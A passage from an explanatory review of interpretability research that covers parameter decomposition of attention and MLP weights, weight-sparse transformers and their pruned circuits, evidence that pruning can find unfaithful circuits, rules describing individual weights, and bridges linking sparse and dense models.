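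Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. A network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case agreement between runs is the wrong test. They also note that calling the components a network's "ground truth" mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. Both points are fair, and they imply that a researcher who finds a subcomponent for some behaviour has found one useful way of dividing up the weights, and another run may divide them differently.

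### Attention across several heads

Transcoders leave attention heads as they are, while VPD treats attention matrices like any others. To decide where to look, a head computes a "query" vector from the current token and a "key" vector from each earlier one, and gives more attention to tokens whose keys match the query. VPD splits the matrices that produce these vectors. The attention score between two positions then becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix:

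Score = Σ (v_Q·x)(u_Qᵀ R u_K)(v_K·y)

Here x and y are the activations at the current and earlier positions, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between them. The first and last factors measure how strongly each subcomponent responds to its token. The middle factor comes from the weights alone and shows how well the two subcomponents match at that distance.

In the second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents. One query-key pair was important on nearly every token and matched most strongly at short distances. The pair had substantial weights in several heads, and removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference to the average attention pattern. Attention to recent tokens therefore seems to be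 one mechanism spread over several heads. The usual description of such a model would instead pick out the one head in this layer that mostly attends to the previous token.

The same query subcomponent also matched a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Different heads used this pair to attend back over different distances, perhaps to keep track of open brackets and lists.

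A more specialised query subcomponent responded to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matched two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". Together they detected phrases like "it is" and "there are". The detector was crude and sometimes connected a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues could not say whether a larger model would do this better or whether the second layer is too early for a cleaner version.

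### Editing one subcomponent

Because subcomponents are parts of the real weights, a researcher can change one and put it back. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by predicting "o" after opening characters such as a colon. A colon has many other uses, so changing how the model treats all colons would not work. They chose a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that was important on the first character of emoticons and rarely elsewhere. They left its read direction v alone and replaced its write direction u with one that raises the score of "o":

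W′ = W − (u + αe)vᵀ

The unit vector e points in the output direction for "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent takes a negative value on emoticons, so the two negatives cancel.

The edit worked, with some side effects. The team compared it with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that learns a small low-rank change to a matrix from examples. With 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on text near emoticons, but more across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both.

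The team chose emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to them, so they call the example cherry-picked. The edit shows that the label on this subcomponent was good enough to predict what changing the subcomponent would do. Editing subcomponents looks most useful when there are few training examples, or when someone needs to know what an edit does.

### Objections

The most obvious objection to VPD is that it may not scale. The decomposed model is tiny by current standards, yet decomposing it took roughly a quarter as many tokens as its original training, and each batch required running the model several times. Larger models will probably need a larger importance function and a longer adversarial search.

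The importance function is an eight-layer transformer with about 540 million parameters, calculated from its published dimensions. That is 19 times as many as the weights it helps to explain. It also takes the whole text as input, including later tokens that the language model has not reached, because a subcomponent acting on one word may matter only for a later prediction. But a list of 205 important subcomponents then depends on a network that nobody has interpreted. Researchers can check the list by running the model with masks, but they cannot yet replace the function with a simple rule for when each subcomponent is needed.

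Importance also misses some structure by design. If a model uses two mechanisms on every token, the importance and frequency losses do little to separate them. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a different weakness, that the function treats importance as nearly all or nothing. They suggest training it to rank subcomponents by how much accuracy each one adds, so a researcher could choose between a short, rough description and a longer, more accurate one.

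A list of important subcomponents does not explain how they interact. The team connected them in attribution graphs, using gradients to estimate how strongly each affects the next on one prompt. Nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph alone, because it gives a single number for what may be a complicated interaction inside the neurons. Preliminary measurements suggest that most subcomponents interact with few others inside the neurons, which would make a full account of these interactions more feasible.

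The last difficulty is deciding which subcomponents belong together. Each one sits in a single matrix and has rank one, while a real mechanism may have a higher rank or cross several layers. In toy models, researchers could group the pieces by hand because they knew the answer. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues used an algorithm that looks for the cheapest description:

Cost = Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + αrᵢ)

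Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of times group i is important, rᵢ is its total rank, and α sets how heavily a group's size is penalized. Merging two subcomponents avoids naming both when they are needed together, but includes an unneeded one when only one is needed. With 10,000 equally frequent subcomponents, two that are important together half the time merge if α is below about 6.6, and this threshold rises to about 60 if they are important together 90 percent of the time.

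The team did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own. The algorithm also compares importances only at the same token position. In an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, the query acts at the current token and the key at an earlier one, so the algorithm might never group them, even though neither is useful without the other.

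## Training models whose weights are mostly zero

Weight-sparse training produces a new model, whereas parameter decomposition splits up the weights of an existing one. Nearly all of the new model's weights are exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few other parts of the model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) to find circuits that people can follow down to individual weights.

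A circuit from a sparse model helps explain ordinary models only if it describes the sparse model correctly and the sparse model works in much the same way as an ordinary one. The evidence on the first condition is mixed, and there is very little evidence on the second.

### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are small transformers trained on Python code, most of them with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. After every training step, the researchers keep the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep all the weights at first, then steadily reduce the share they keep over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

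Suppose a matrix has the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.7 after a training step, and the training algorithm keeps only the two largest in magnitude. It sets −0.1 and 0.4 to zero but still calculates updates for them at the next step. If either update is large enough, that weight becomes nonzero again and replaces a smaller one. Training can therefore change which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

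The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the model. The main limit is still on connections, whereas the sparse transformer described earlier limited how many neurons could be active. The model keeps one dense component, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

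Weight sparsity also gives the residual stream meaningful axes, because rotating them would turn a few nonzero weights into many. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao adds that weight sparsity is a simple way to be sure a model has no interference weights, the small accidental connections that make dense models harder to study.

Allowing fewer nonzero weights at a fixed width makes the model's predictions worse but its circuits smaller. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes its predictions better and its circuits smaller.

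### Pruning the model to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could make the choice. A node in these circuits is a single neuron, one coordinate of an attention head's query, key or value vector, or one residual channel at a point where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

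Every node i has a trainable score τᵢ. If the score is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes the node at its average value over the training text, at every position in every prompt. It adjusts the scores to minimise:

Loss = task loss + α × number of nodes kept

The constant α sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. Switching a node on or off has no useful gradient, so the algorithm substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. After the search, the researchers keep just enough nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the correct answer. They also fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's final logits, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

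To tune the search's settings, the researchers ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task. The task loss rewards the correct answer whether or not the full model would have given it.

### A circuit for closing quotes

In Python, a string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The breakdown below follows the published description.

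| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|
| Residual channels for the two kinds of opening quote | 2 | 0 |
| Neurons in the first MLP block | 2 | 4 |
| Residual channels that these neurons write to | 2 | 2 |
| The same two channels, where an attention head reads them | 2 | 0 |
| The head's query, key and value | 3 | 2 |
| Residual channel that the head writes to | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons read both quote channels. One produces a "quote detector", which is positive for either kind of opening quote. The other produces a "quote type classifier", which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

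An attention head in layer 10 then uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the earlier token with the largest key, which is the opening quote, and copies the classifier's value to the last token. If that value is 1 and the opening quote receives 90 percent of the attention, the head writes about 0.9, which favours a closing double quote. For a single quote, it writes about −0.9.

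Gao and colleagues tested the constant-query claim on the whole training distribution. Fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. A constant therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the query's effect on the loss.

The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons, the query-key pair and the value channel to the rest of the model. Some of the circuit's nodes respond to only one thing throughout the training text, while others also respond to things unrelated to this task.

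### Size, sufficiency and necessity

Averaged across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuits are sufficient for their tasks because the search keeps only circuits that reach the target loss with everything else fixed at its average. To test necessity, Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit from the full model, and the model's performance on the task collapsed.

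Counting edges favours sparse models. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only a few. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) deleted 70 or 90 percent of the weights in a trained image classifier and then retrained it. Circuits for recognising one class of image then had about a third or a ninth as many weights as in the dense model, but slightly more nodes (between 15.6 and 15.9 percent of the total, compared with 15.0 percent).

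Gao and colleagues' result does not seem to come only from counting edges. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on models trained on simple stories, counting nodes instead of edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

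Weight sparsity also does not guarantee that the units selected for a circuit are necessary. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 small. On two of four tasks, removing the units they selected barely reduced the model's preference for the right answer, or even increased it. But about a third of this model's weights were nonzero, and Yan and colleagues ranked its units by gradients instead of learning a mask, so the result is weak evidence about the much sparser models.

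### A prediction about brackets

The best evidence that these circuits can describe the sparse model comes from a task about nested lists. The model must predict one closing bracket at the end of a row in a flat list and two in a nested one. In Gao and colleagues' account, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A later head uses this average as a measure of nesting depth and predicts two brackets if it is above a threshold.

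Averaging is an unreliable way to count. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, wrong |

Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of misleading input, and the full model made the mistakes that the circuit predicted. The error on long lists also closely tracked the value of the depth channel. This is a strong result because the researchers found the circuit without using these inputs or mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may count brackets in a similar way.

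The published circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is simpler than the mechanism in the model because the researchers removed some parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have more than 1,200 edges to the rest of the model. One of the omitted layers seems mostly to amplify the depth signal. Replacing its contribution to that channel with a simple linear function of the earlier signal raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, while removing the contribution raised it by 0.004.

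### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which replaces irrelevant activations with values from other inputs. They argued that fixing nodes at their average values was still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because putting a model into an unusual state should hurt its performance much more often than it helps.

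The weakness in this argument is that pruning searches for the exceptions. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ possible circuits of 30 nodes, and pruning only has to find one that gives the right answers. Earlier researchers had found that choosing which parts to keep can make even a network with random weights do well on image tasks.

Drori tested for this problem during the Anthropic Fellows Program, using three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in sentences with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. Drori set removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values. The circuits looked interpretable, but four kinds of evidence suggested they did not match the models they came from.

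Pruning can find a circuit that performs a task the model never learned. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this nonsense task with more than 95 percent accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was only a little harder.

A circuit could also leave out a step that the model uses. In the original model, one attention head attended from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its value nodes responded strongly to names and barely to anything else. The circuit therefore does not show that the original head locates the name.

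Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One was positive for male names in the original model but negative for female names in the circuit. Another separated questions from statements in the circuit, but its value at the end of a sentence did not separate them in the original model.

The last kind of evidence came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The pruning data paired only names of opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the correct pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the search 100 times on one model with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender. The original model gave it an average probability of 0.81 on those sentences, so it could not have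 been relying on the opposite of the second name's gender.

These results don't carry over directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori used different models and zero ablation. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

### The normalisation loophole

Part of the problem comes from the normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Pruning removes most of what the model writes to the stream, so the divisor shrinks and normalisation enlarges whatever remains.

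Suppose ten nodes in the original model each add 1 in the direction of the correct answer, and everything else in the stream has a length of 99.5 at right angles to it. The total length is about 100, so the answer's share after normalisation is 10/100 = 0.1. Now suppose a circuit keeps only one of the ten nodes, and everything else shrinks to a length of 3. The total length falls to √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, so the answer's share rises to 1/3.16 = 0.32, about three times its original value, even though the circuit keeps only a tenth of the evidence for the answer.

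Drori closed this loophole by recording the divisors in the original model and reusing them in the pruned model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalised better to names with the same gender in the wider of two models but worse in the narrower one, so the loophole is not the only cause of the failures.

This effect can also distort comparisons between models. Zhang limited it by never letting a divisor fall below its value in the full model. Without this limit, the pruned image classifiers' circuits could look smaller than the dense classifier's.

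### Repairing the pruning

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and does not think the results count against sparse training. Drori mainly concludes that researchers should stop judging methods only by how small a circuit they can find at a given loss, because that rewards misleading circuits. This seems right, but it also means that the advantage of sparse models should be tested again with a better way of extracting circuits.

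In the online discussion, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition reported similar failures and attributed them to removing everything outside the circuit at once, which lets the search exploit effects that cancel out. The researcher suggested removing random or adversarially chosen subsets during pruning, as adversarial parameter decomposition does. The researcher thought this would also remove the need to fix the normalisation divisors, but did not report trying it on sparse models.

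A simpler change is to train the circuit to reproduce the model's decisions instead of the correct answers. Zhang did this for the image classifiers. Training this way rules out nonsense tasks, because the model doesn't perform them, but it would not rule out Drori's shortcut for pronouns unless the prompts included names of the same gender.

Zhang then tested whether the resulting circuits contained what the original model depends on. Deleting 70 percent of the dense classifier's weights, without retraining, lowered its accuracy on American alligators from 92 to 48 percent. Restoring the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92 percent. Across 100 classes, restoring the weights inside a class's own circuit recovered 93 percent of the loss in that class's log-probability. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere recovered at most 42 percent.

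Mask-based pruning can therefore find parts that matter to the original model. But each of these circuits has roughly 11,000 nodes, too many for a person to read, and the experiment does not show how the nodes interact.

### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can also study a sparse model without extracting circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a method for finding when a single weight matters across the whole training distribution. The method sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. It then gives these places to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python programs, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

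To test a rule, they keep the weight at zero except where the rule applies, and then do the opposite:

Recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the rule applies − original loss) / ΔCE

Inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight restored everywhere else − original loss) / ΔCE

Suppose ΔCE, the rise in loss when the weight is zero everywhere, is 0.0010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves a rise of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25 and it applies to no more than half of all tokens.

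The rule about "import" and "from" describes a real weight in one of Gao and colleagues' models, with a recovery of 100 percent and an inverse of zero. The researchers tested rules on new text and used a stricter standard that discounts lucky samples. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
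| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a higher range of 12 to 31 percent for the sparse models. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference version of the study, gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. The stricter figures are a better guide because many rules for dense weights failed on new samples. On new text, 85 to 90 percent of the variation in scores across weights was stable for the sparse models, compared with 47 percent for Pythia-70M.

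Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, since they have the same architecture and training data. Part of the gap between them may still arise because removing one weight from a dense model usually changes the loss so little that noise can hide any pattern. Absolute rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

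A neuron's individual weights can show details that its label leaves out. One neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector for verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its input weights respond to those verbs, but others lower its value after verbs of thought, such as "believed", or near commas and full stops.

This method avoids Drori's main objection because it changes one weight in an otherwise intact model, without a large search over removals. It also aims to explain less, since a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Removing weights one at a time can also miss a weight whose function another weight can also perform. Even in the best case, about 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some of them may have a clear role that the rules can't express. One weight that helps close strings scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current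 token, but 0.83 when they could look back up to eight tokens.

### Cost and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Modern AI chips multiply dense blocks of numbers very quickly, but this speed doesn't help when the nonzero weights are scattered. On an H100, the units for dense matrix multiplication are about 16 times faster than the general-purpose units that could skip the zeros. Training also requires calculating an update for every weight, including those at zero.

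Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models of this kind to ever match dense ones in efficiency, so developers are unlikely to train their leading models this way. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. Longer training improved the models' predictions but usually made their circuits larger, so it doesn't solve this problem.

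More complex tasks are also harder to explain. Gao and colleagues gave only a partial account of how a model tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, and some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways forward: training sparse models more efficiently and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

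### Bridges to a dense model

To connect a sparse model to a dense one, Gao and colleagues train the sparse model alongside a set of bridges. Before each attention or MLP block, one bridge translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and another translates back. If dᵢ and sᵢ are the dense and sparse activations before block i, and fᵢ and gᵢ are the two translations, one part of the training loss is:

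Σᵢ [error(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + error(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

The other part comes from hybrid runs. In some, the dense model processes the text as far as block i, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model finishes the calculation. In others, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Training penalises the KL divergence between each hybrid's output and the dense model's. A four-layer model has eight blocks, which allows 256 mixtures of sparse and dense blocks, but training uses only those that switch models once.

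Hybrid runs are a stricter test than comparing final outputs because the two models have to match at every boundary between blocks. If the sparse model finished the task too early or too late, its activations would be hard to translate. The models could still differ in the steps inside a block, and the bridges could compensate for some differences between them.

Gao and colleagues tested bridges on two tasks with four-layer models. In the first, they gave the models a string that opened with a double quote and picked out the sparse model's "quote type" channel. They calculated how much this channel would change if the opening quote were single, then used the bridge to convert that difference into a change in the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote.

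The second task was to predict a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". The researchers shifted a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to predict a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

These results show that the two models have corresponding directions for two hand-picked features. Like steering across models through a crosscoder, they do not show that the dense model computes those features with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, to limit the compute needed.

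They also found that sparse and dense models tend to do poorly on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random seeds. This is evidence that the models behave similarly, but different mechanisms could produce similar behaviour.

### Making an existing model sparse

Another approach is to make a trained dense model sparse, but this can change how the model works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports training GPT-2 further so that it used fewer attention connections. The new circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40 to 50 percent. The researchers wanted a simpler model, not a description of the old one, so they did not consider this a failure. But the difference matters to anyone trying to explain the original GPT-2, because roughly half of the circuit changed.

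Yan and colleagues stay closer to the original by replacing each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They choose the nonzero entries to minimise the average error on real activations h:

E‖hW − hAB‖²

For a single matrix in GPT-2 small, this method nearly preserved the model's loss after a few thousand tokens of data, while transcoders needed about a million. Its circuits also had fewer edges than transcoder circuits at the same loss.

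When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 with sparse versions, errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much data. Because the adjustment trained the model to predict text rather than to match GPT-2's outputs or activations, it may have lowered the loss without making the sparse version a more faithful copy of GPT-2.
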